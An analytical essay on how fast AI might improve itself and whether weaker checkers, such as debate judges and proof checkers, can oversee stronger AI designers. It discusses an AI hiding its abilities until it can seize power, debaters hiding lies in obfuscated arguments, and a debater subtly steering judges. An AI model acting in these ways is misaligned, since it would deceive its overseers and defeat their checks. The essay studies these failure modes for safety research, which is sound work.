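Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, describes Yudkowsky as expecting AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to other fields. Part of Yudkowsky's case is an analogy with primate evolution. A human brain is built much like a chimpanzee's and is only about three times as large, so someone watching chimpanzees would have had little warning of the jump to human technology.

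Christiano thinks AI will improve itself by doing research much as people do, and will get better at it gradually, so "smart enough to improve itself" isn't a threshold that AI suddenly crosses. He argues that before any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, earlier systems will either have killed everyone in "more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research. An AI that could build nanobots would therefore appear in a world that already had AI systems nearly as good, and their inventions.

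This could fail if an AI hid its abilities while it waited for a chance to act. Christiano answers that companies constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and this training would weed out any system that held back. He expects that by the time one AI could develop nanotechnology, another would have done something slightly less impressive. His argument is persuasive for skills that companies train and test, but less so for skills they don't, because a system could write excellent code and still conceal that it knew how to design a pathogen.

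The analogy with primates has a similar weakness. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for engineering, so their failure to do any is weak evidence of how ability grows when someone is trying to increase it. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model more useful than the last.

Events since 2022 fit Christiano's picture better. AI has proved major theorems and improved Google's chips, and it does a growing share of AI research, but no AI is close to building nanotechnology. The closest thing to a jump was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers whether that jump was real. Anthropic may have trained an unusually large model, in which case progress would return to a slower pace with later models, or it may have tuned the model to its own benchmarks. Even taken at face value, the jump put the model only about six months ahead of the trend.

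But Christiano still thinks AI could go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition in years rather than decades, with "a real chance that it's months". He sees no strong technological hurdle around the human level, and expects that AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing a large majority within a few years. He also thinks a catastrophe might well look like an abrupt coup. He gives people very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful AI with the wrong goals is already running on a server farm.

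So Christiano and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about what comes before such a system. If the intermediate systems exist for five years, people can use them to build defences and do safety research. If they exist for only three months, the defenders might run out of time even if Christiano is right about the order of events.

### Can AI improve itself without more chips?

Companies make AI better by using more computing power or by improving the software, which here means everything except the hardware, including the training methods and the data. Adding computing power requires building factories and power stations. If AI could get much better through software alone, Good's feedback loop could run without waiting for that construction.

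Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that the same chips could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of the model, and Forethought expects that number to reach the millions within a few years. In 2025, the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. Forethought guesses that with so many copies doing research, it might double every month or two.

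Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. In this example, progress continues but slows down.

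Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1.1 months and so on. Their total never exceeds eight months, however many there are. In this toy model the software becomes infinitely good by then, so some physical limit would have to slow progress first.

Whether progress accelerates or slows depends on whether each doubling of the software takes less or more than twice as much research as the one before. Forethought measures this with r, the number of times the software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles once. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

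| r | First five doublings, in days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | Slows, after a 32-fold gain in ten months |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | Steady, with more than a 4,000-fold gain in a year |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | Accelerates, and reaches a physical limit within 12 weeks |

Even the first row isn't very reassuring. Forethought thinks a gain of that size is roughly comparable to a year of recent AI progress from all causes, including new chips, but the gain would start from systems that could already do all of AI research.

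To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI's middle estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its middle estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought thinks these figures leave out some kinds of progress, especially new abilities, so it raises its guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and the AI researchers in this scenario would not.

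The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea of an intelligence explosion, argues that ideas get harder to find. In his best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is true, but it doesn't imply that r is below 1. That increase is just over four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the four decades it covers, so r was around 5. Forethought gives similar figures, 5 to 7, for the cost of computing.

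Another of Thorstad's arguments is harder to answer. In chess and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. If invention works the same way, making the software a thousand times as efficient might give the world a thousand times as many AI engineers, each only somewhat better than before. That would still be a huge workforce, but much of Yudkowsky's argument is about a better mind, and many ordinary minds might not discover what a better one would.

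Epoch AI itself thinks the data behind all these estimates are poor. Its researchers measured effort in language models by counting papers in that field, which misses ideas from elsewhere. For example, modern language models rely on the residual connection, which came from work on image recognition. Counting only the staff and chips at AI companies misses academic research. For output, the researchers have only an average rate of improvement, so they have to assume that progress was constant.

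The underlying model is also being applied far outside the conditions it was developed for. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but in an intelligence explosion that number might grow a thousandfold. Taken literally, the model implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

Epoch AI also used OpenAI's spending and staff to estimate that computing power makes up about two-thirds of the research input. If computing power can't grow, extra AI researchers would then have only a third of the effect. Dividing r by three puts all of Epoch's estimates below 1 and would turn Forethought's range of 1 to 4 into roughly 0.3 to 1.3. Epoch would rather see experiments than more arguments over such data. One such experiment would give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how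 much they discover.

### A million researchers sharing the same chips

That correction is a version of the best objection to a software explosion. AI researchers can't tell which training methods work by thought alone. They have to test them, and each test uses chips. This bottleneck is milder than the one in medicine, where researchers also have to wait for patients. But with a fixed number of chips, a million brilliant researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

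Economists have a formula for how far one input can replace another:

Y = (½Lᵖ + ½Kᵖ)^(1/p)

Here Y is the speed of research, L is the amount of thinking and K is the amount of computing power, all measured relative to today. The number p describes how easily thinking can replace computing. If p is negative and K stays fixed, research can never go faster than 2^(−1/p) times today's speed, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers.

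| p | Maximum speed of research, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No maximum |

Epoch AI has pointed to a study of American manufacturing in which p was about −0.4. If p were similar in AI research, an explosion would end almost as soon as it began.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by a co-author of the Forethought report, replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists typically measured p when the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, but an explosion would change the equivalent ratio by a factor of many thousands. They also measured the effect of adding workers, while the AIs doing the research would be getting smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times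 as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

His most important reply is that research depends on experiments, and doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and those still take as much computing power. But the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments of that size the world can run has been falling for a decade, and software kept improving. OpenAI also accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

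This is good evidence that small experiments can achieve a lot, but it isn't conclusive. Bigger computers may also have helped because each increase in size let researchers look for methods that only work at the new size, where nobody had yet found the easy ones. With the chips fixed, those easy discoveries would run out.

A commenter found a problem with the formula by applying it to Bob, a hypothetical researcher of average ability and rather slow, who is the only person working on AI and has all of today's chips. The formula would imply that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make his research only a few times faster, yet today's companies obviously go far faster than Bob would. The maximum speedup depends on where the calculation starts, and nobody has a good reason to start it at the present day. The specific limits in the table are therefore unreliable, although some limit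 may well exist.

The co-author thinks p probably lies between −0.2 and 0. If so, the shortage of chips would hardly matter in the early stages of an explosion but might stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that, within a year, software alone could improve AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in the computing power used for training. He takes the explosion seriously but thinks it probably won't go that far that fast. Even so, 10 to 40% is a very high probability for something that would leave other people's AI so far behind.

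Training time could also slow progress, since leading models can take months to train. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month training run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. Each generation would then arrive sooner than the last. Companies will also keep buying chips, so assuming fixed hardware makes an intelligence explosion look harder than it would be.

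### From software to factories

After a software explosion, an AI would have far better designs but much the same factories as before. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that physical production would start growing later than intelligence and grow more slowly. At first, AI would direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then build more robots, and Forethought thinks their factories could double about once a year. Nanotechnology would eventually take over production, and by Forethought's estimate it might eventually copy itself in days or weeks.

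The middle stage is the easiest to check against data. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that robots could do all the work, but with 2017 production methods and no new inventions. Such an economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years counting the time needed to build factories.

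That is much faster than present growth of a few per cent, mainly because Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building far more factories would be pointless without workers to run them, but an economy that can manufacture robot workers can put nearly all its output into growth. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

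The first doubling would take several years, because there are few robots today and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the following two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Once the robot economy is growing at full speed, a two-year head start gives the leader four times the production of its rivals. That could easily decide a war, but it is far smaller than the 8,000-fold gap that opens in six months when software doubles every two weeks. The extra production also takes a lot of land and electricity, so rivals would probably notice it.

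### Ten-day solar panels

Energy could be the main limit on growth. Solar panels and the equipment around them have to generate as much energy as it took to make them before they can contribute energy to expansion. With present methods, this takes about 1.6 years, counting every indirect input.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder describes the minimal solar power system that Epoch AI had cited, which would generate as much energy as it took to build much sooner. Today's panels are heavy mostly because they have to survive outdoors for decades, while his would last one year. They would be thin plastic films that robots unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. Each film would contain two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light extremely well, with each layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre of film would weigh about 100 grams.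 Batteries made mainly from iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium cables would carry it up to 1,000 kilometres.

This system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about 10 days. If all that energy went into making more of the system, capacity could double in about a week, since new panels would immediately help to produce the next ones. Binder then adds the energy needed to build the factories, which raises the doubling time to 13 days, and production delays, which raise it to 16. Across four versions of the design, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain.

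The physics looks sound, but several parts aren't ready. Perovskite panels of this kind are not yet in large-scale use, and the battery design depends on a catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours rather than a year. At about 100 terawatts, a little over five times the world's present power use, the panels would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium. Seawater could supply more iodine at a higher price, and Binder thinks a design without caesium should be possible.

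The calculation also covers only energy. Binder says robots and silicon chips have much longer supply chains and might grow more slowly, and he finds them harder to work out from first principles. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That objection is fair, and it applies to exploratory engineering generally.

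The energy limit would slow even nanotechnology somewhat. Binder expects that it too would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a continent. Only machines that did everything on the spot might double in days.

An attacker might not need an industrial explosion. A cyberattack needs no new factories, and a pathogen needs very few. But the vaccines and air filters to stop the pathogen have to reach billions of people, so slow production could make it harder to defend against a virus, even though it gives some protection against armies of robots.

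### How long do people take to adopt a technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect change to take decades because, after someone invents a method, people still have to build useful products with it and get others to adopt them. These delays have little to do with energy or materials. Factories gained little from electricity for decades after the first power stations opened, because owners first had to rearrange whole buildings around many small motors in place of one large steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need similar time to adapt to AI, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous.

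Binder replies that AI workers would be more like a wave of skilled recruits than a new kind of machine, because an employer could just give them tasks. He also thinks rules against robots would be hard to sustain, since investment would move to whichever country allowed the robots. He calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

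That may be right for someone forecasting the size of the economy in 2060. For defenders, a few extra years could decide whether they succeed. But Narayanan and Kapoor's history is about businesses that follow the law and worry about their customers. A system trying to seize power would not wait for a hospital's approval, and the hospital might well be slow to adopt the AI meant to protect it.

### Where things stood at the end of 2026

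By late 2026 AI was already speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to staff and internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times.

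Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

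In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. That is some evidence against the compute objection, but not a test of it, because people still lead most of the research and the company hasn't had to work with a fixed supply of chips.

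Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. If that work had taken no time and the rest had gone at its old speed, the work overall would have been only about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Most of the doubling METR estimated would then have to come from AI helping with work that people still led, or from other causes.

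METR also measures AI ability by time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that tenfold yearly growth continued, the best models would complete seven-week tasks by the end of 2027.

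The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could plausibly make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error that large moves the date of any milestone by only about four months. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

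It is less clear how far these results carry over to real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI improved at real work at METR's pace, its horizon there would be only a year and a half behind. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations.

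AI also does worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that can run any experiment but can't tell which ones are worth running would still need people to choose them, and Forethought's model starts only once AI no longer needs that help.

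Forecasts of when AI will outperform human experts differ widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. Its forecasters gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In April and May of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel of experts and successful forecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happened by 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median forecaster said 2047.

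The panel answered before METR's autumn results, and "every" occupation is a strict condition, since a single profession where AI lagged would delay the date. Neither point comes close to explaining a twenty-year difference, especially since beating top experts is harder than beating the 90th percentile. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on evidence that AI was speeding up research at a single company, so its forecast would be much weaker if that speed-up stalled.

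The time between milestones may matter more to defenders than the dates. The AI Futures Project thinks it might take AI only months to go from replacing the best AI researchers to beating top experts at nearly everything. The panel's dates are compatible with either gradual or sudden progress, but even a sudden advance in 2049 would leave people more than twenty years to prepare.

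## Can a weaker checker judge a stronger designer's work?

People can use a stronger system's designs safely only if they can tell the good ones from the bad, however much warning they get. Sometimes that is very easy. In September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number from an old public challenge, into the two primes that multiply to make it. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude helped adapt existing software to run on graphics chips (GPUs). The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 chips running at once.

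Checking the answer takes one multiplication, and the checker doesn't have to trust Claude or know how it searched. Each prime has 135 digits, so multiplying them by hand means multiplying about 18,000 pairs of digits, which would take a few days. A laptop takes far less than a thousandth of a second. Anyone can check the last three digits by hand. The primes that Weis (2026) published in *RSA-896* end in 919 and 489. The product of those endings is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

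Better engineering has made factoring faster, but it is still much harder than checking the answer. Sixteen days earlier, Eric Lu had set the previous record by factoring an 862-bit number, as Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored*. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes these records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. It estimates that a 2,048-bit number, the standard size for encryption keys, would be about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896. A laptop could still check the factors of such a number almost instantly by multiplying them.

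Factoring belongs to the class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has some evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If a computer can also find the answer in polynomial time, the problem is in the smaller class P. Most computer scientists think that many NP problems are not in P, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases. AI overturned two related beliefs about hard problems in October 2026, so this one could be wrong too. But if it were, answers would become easier to find without becoming harder to check.

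A problem in NP is only guaranteed to have easily checked evidence when the answer is "yes". If someone claims that a certain wind will destroy a bridge, an engineer can check with one calculation, but one calculation isn't enough to check a claim that no wind will destroy it. Most questions about safety are of this second kind.

### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two strong AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Suppose one AI, Alice, proposes a bridge. The other, Bob, names a wind that he thinks will destroy it, and the judge calculates whether the bridge would survive that wind. The judge doesn't need to be able to design a bridge or think of the wind. If Bob is very good at finding such winds, his failure to find one is evidence that the bridge is safe. Researchers call methods like this scalable oversight,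 because people and weaker AI systems use them to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Longer debates can settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limited number of turns. No person could work that out, but two perfect players can settle it by playing one game, and a beginner can count the score at the end.

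Another of their examples is counting primes. In a small version, Alice says there are 12 primes up to 32, when there are 11. The rules make her split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her two counts have to add up to 12, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then has to split that half again.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
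|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 32 | 12 | 11 | 6 up to 16, and 6 from 17 |
| 17 to 32 | 6 | 5 | 3 up to 24, and 3 from 25 |
| 25 to 32 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 28, and 2 from 29 |
| 25 to 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 up to 26, and 1 from 27 |
| 27 to 28 | 1 | 0 | 27 is prime, 28 is not |

The judge now has to decide whether 27 is prime. It is 3 × 9, so Alice loses. Before that, the judge only had to add pairs of small numbers. If Alice had said 11, Bob would have had no false half to pick, and she would have passed the last check. Each move halves the range, so a debate about all the primes below a trillion takes only about 40 moves.

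Ordinary arguments don't have such clear rules. In the holiday debate that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen wrongly. Debate can work on questions like this only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show when that is true.

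### When Bob can't find the lie

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he has to count the primes himself. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n binary digits. With 300 binary digits, that is about 10⁴⁵ steps, far more than any computer could do. Their theorem avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real AI will have.

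*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that assumption for a smaller class of problems. Alice writes out her argument in steps that a person could judge, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. For a long legal contract, a person would need to read only a few sentences.

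The judge can also ignore nearly all of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a computation of s simple steps, the judge needs to read only log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million steps, that is 23 bits. Bob uses 20 to say where the mistake is, and the other three are Alice's result for that step and the step's two inputs.

The drawback is that Alice has to write everything out in a form people can follow. A programmer in her position would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable version can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

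She could instead state only her main claims and give details of whichever one Bob challenges, as she did with the primes. But then she can hide a lie where neither of them can find it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They came across it when they had people debate one another, and they had no solution.

Before September 2026, RSA-896 would have been a good example. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. With 15 the remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. Both debaters could have known that RSA-896 wasn't prime. But Alice could have said that it was, divided the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and claimed that no range contained a factor. Bob would have known that one of those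 claims was false, but he would have needed about 30 GPU-years of computing to find out which. In this case the judge could have run the quick test too, but most questions don't have one.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have Bob give a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of finding the lie. Alice then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. In the RSA example, Bob would give each range one chance in a thousand of containing the factor. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can only guess, and she gains almost nothing.

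An honest Alice can also lose under the new rules. If her conclusion depends on a great many claims all being true, Bob can give each claim a slightly low probability, and together these make the conclusion look unlikely. She is sure to win only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. The judge will reject unstable arguments even when they are correct.

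An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three other researchers, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed it, and the corrected version came out in July 2026. So even experts in catching hidden errors had missed one in their own proof. Beth Barnes had already commented on the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She was impressed by the technical work but doubted that it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

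The newest version of the method is simpler. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the question of whether most papers in a field support some claim. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. If Bob checks ten of the 66 at random, he has about a 95% chance of finding a false one. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single false one changes the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to such errors.

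This saves a lot of work when the argument has several layers. With three layers and 99 claims under each claim, a full check would cover 970,299 claims. If every layer is as stable as the 66 papers, each run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance. Li and colleagues also proved that no set of rules can do fundamentally better if it uses only people's answers to questions and no knowledge of how they reach those answers.

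Surveys of evidence tend to be stable, but a lot of engineering isn't. If a machine works only when all of its thousand parts work, one bad part makes Alice's claim false, and Bob may have to check every part. An aircraft that can land safely after losing any one engine is easier to defend. Debate would therefore favour designs with backup parts and wide margins, which are safer anyway, but it would also reject some good designs that lack them.

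Debate also assumes that the two AI systems are equally able and that one of them tells the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) think this may be unrealistic, and in *How to Avoid Debate* they offer a method that needs only one AI. The judge questions the AI and spot-checks a few of the facts or human judgements that its answer relies on. But this method has much the same limit, because it works only if the result would survive a few wrong answers or the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. Earlier researchers had proved that no such method can work for every computation.

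A judge can also reach the correct verdict and still be misled about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can shade its estimates too slightly to change the verdict and still convey information about an unrelated matter, and that this can add up over many rounds. For example, an AI that honestly defended one reactor could choose its evidence so that the engineers came to distrust another.

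These proofs also assume that the AI can break its reasoning into steps. AlphaFold relies on learned regularities, so it couldn't give an opponent a chain of claims to attack. People had to check its predictions against laboratory measurements instead.

### Christiano, Wentworth and the fridge

Engineers check each other's work every day without relying on any of these theorems. In his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano wrote that checking work is "much, much easier" than producing it in virtually every field. When a reader asked for examples, he said that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. He also said that it is easier to see that quantum mechanics explains the existing evidence than to invent it, and much easier to tell that someone has built a good computer chip or quantum computer than to build one.

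Most people who have reviewed others' work would probably agree. But in the chip example, and in another about software, the checker can run the finished product. Christiano was less sure about judging a chip from its design and manufacturing process alone. Bench tests can reveal a faulty chip's errors without causing harm, but nobody could safely test a self-copying machine by releasing it.

Readers also objected that Christiano's examples involve people trying to do good work. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians took eleven years to find his honest mistake. Someone who wanted to deceive them could presumably have hidden a flaw better. Christiano answered that it is harder to make a chip that only seems useful than to make a useful one, and that explaining what is wrong with the fake is easier than making it. That may be true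 of chips, but obfuscated arguments show that it isn't always true.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees with Christiano more deeply. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he looks around his house at things he has bought, such as his desk, keyboard, water bottle and refrigerator. He thinks that if he researched any of them thoroughly, he would usually find that it was bad in some way that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have no reason to do better. He expects that when people hand safety research to AI, the work will likewise have serious faults where nobody thinks to look.

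Wentworth also argues that most real problems aren't in NP. He couldn't write a test that only the best fridge for him would pass, because he doesn't know his own long-term values well enough. In another of his examples, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, which fails if any part is faulty. Even after it fails, one worker can't tell whether his own part was to blame. Debate fails because of the same kind of sensitivity to a single fault.

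A commenter replied that buyers have limited time for each purchase, and that well-reviewed products usually turn out to contain clever ideas the buyer hadn't noticed. Wentworth's example also partly supports the other side. He expects to find the defects if he looks hard enough, so the limit is his time, and cheap AI assistants could spend a week on every object in the house. They would help much less with the fridge, because nobody has stated the standard to check it against. But to contain a superintelligence, people mainly need to catch the defects that could kill them, rather than get the best possible design. Those defects are easier to describe, though a hostile designer would also try harder to hide them.

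A design can be simple enough for people to understand and still be powerful enough to be worth having. The factors of RSA-896 are just two numbers, and the factors of a bank's key would be worth a fortune to a thief. A new drug can be valuable even though its formula fits on one line. Some people think no design can be both simple and powerful enough, so checking designs is beside the point. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *AGI Ruin*, that no AI output could both save the world and be something people could check first.

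In an online argument about nanotechnology, a commenter suggested how people might use this. They would give the AI a list of 1,000 vaccines or steel-making processes that human researchers had already proposed, and it would answer only with the number of the best one. Such an answer contains about ten bits, which leaves very little room for a hidden trick, and people would test its choice anyway. If the AI lied, they would waste one trial. But the AI could only choose among ideas people had already had. Yudkowsky's argument is much harder to answer for technology that would let its owner overpower everyone else, because nobody has an example of a design that is both that powerful and easy to check.

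### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Formal proof is the best case for a weak checker. The prover, human or AI, writes the proof in a precise language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program may be only a few thousand lines long, and it could never have found the proof itself. It checks the proof the same way regardless of the prover's intelligence or goals.

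AI has recently used this method on some of the largest proofs in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). In October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that the company's agents took 24 days and that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

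These results strongly support Christiano's view. The checker is far weaker than the prover but more reliable than the specialists who had read those pages. A proof checker would presumably also have rejected the faulty theorem about debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras did run one of the main theorems on doubly-efficient debate through a proof checker.

But people still have to read the statement of the theorem, and Wentworth's worry applies there. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The classification is much harder to state, because it lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and each needs a definition. If one definition were wrong, the computer would have checked a different theorem. Somebody also has to confirm that the proof adds no assumptions and that the small program has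 no bugs.

For most software, stating what to prove is a much bigger problem. Wentworth imagines paying a contractor to write part of an app. To prove that the code does what he wants, he would first have to express what he wants in a formal language, and he thinks that would usually take at least as much work as writing the code. AI could write the specification for him, but then he would have to check it.

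### What a proof leaves out

When the design is a physical object, the proof also depends on a model of the world. Engineers could prove from a set of equations that a reactor will never overheat. If the equations leave out corrosion, the proof won't cover a reactor with corroded pipes. Likewise, a proof based on the wiring of Thompson's evolved circuit would have missed the cells that affected the output without being wired to it.

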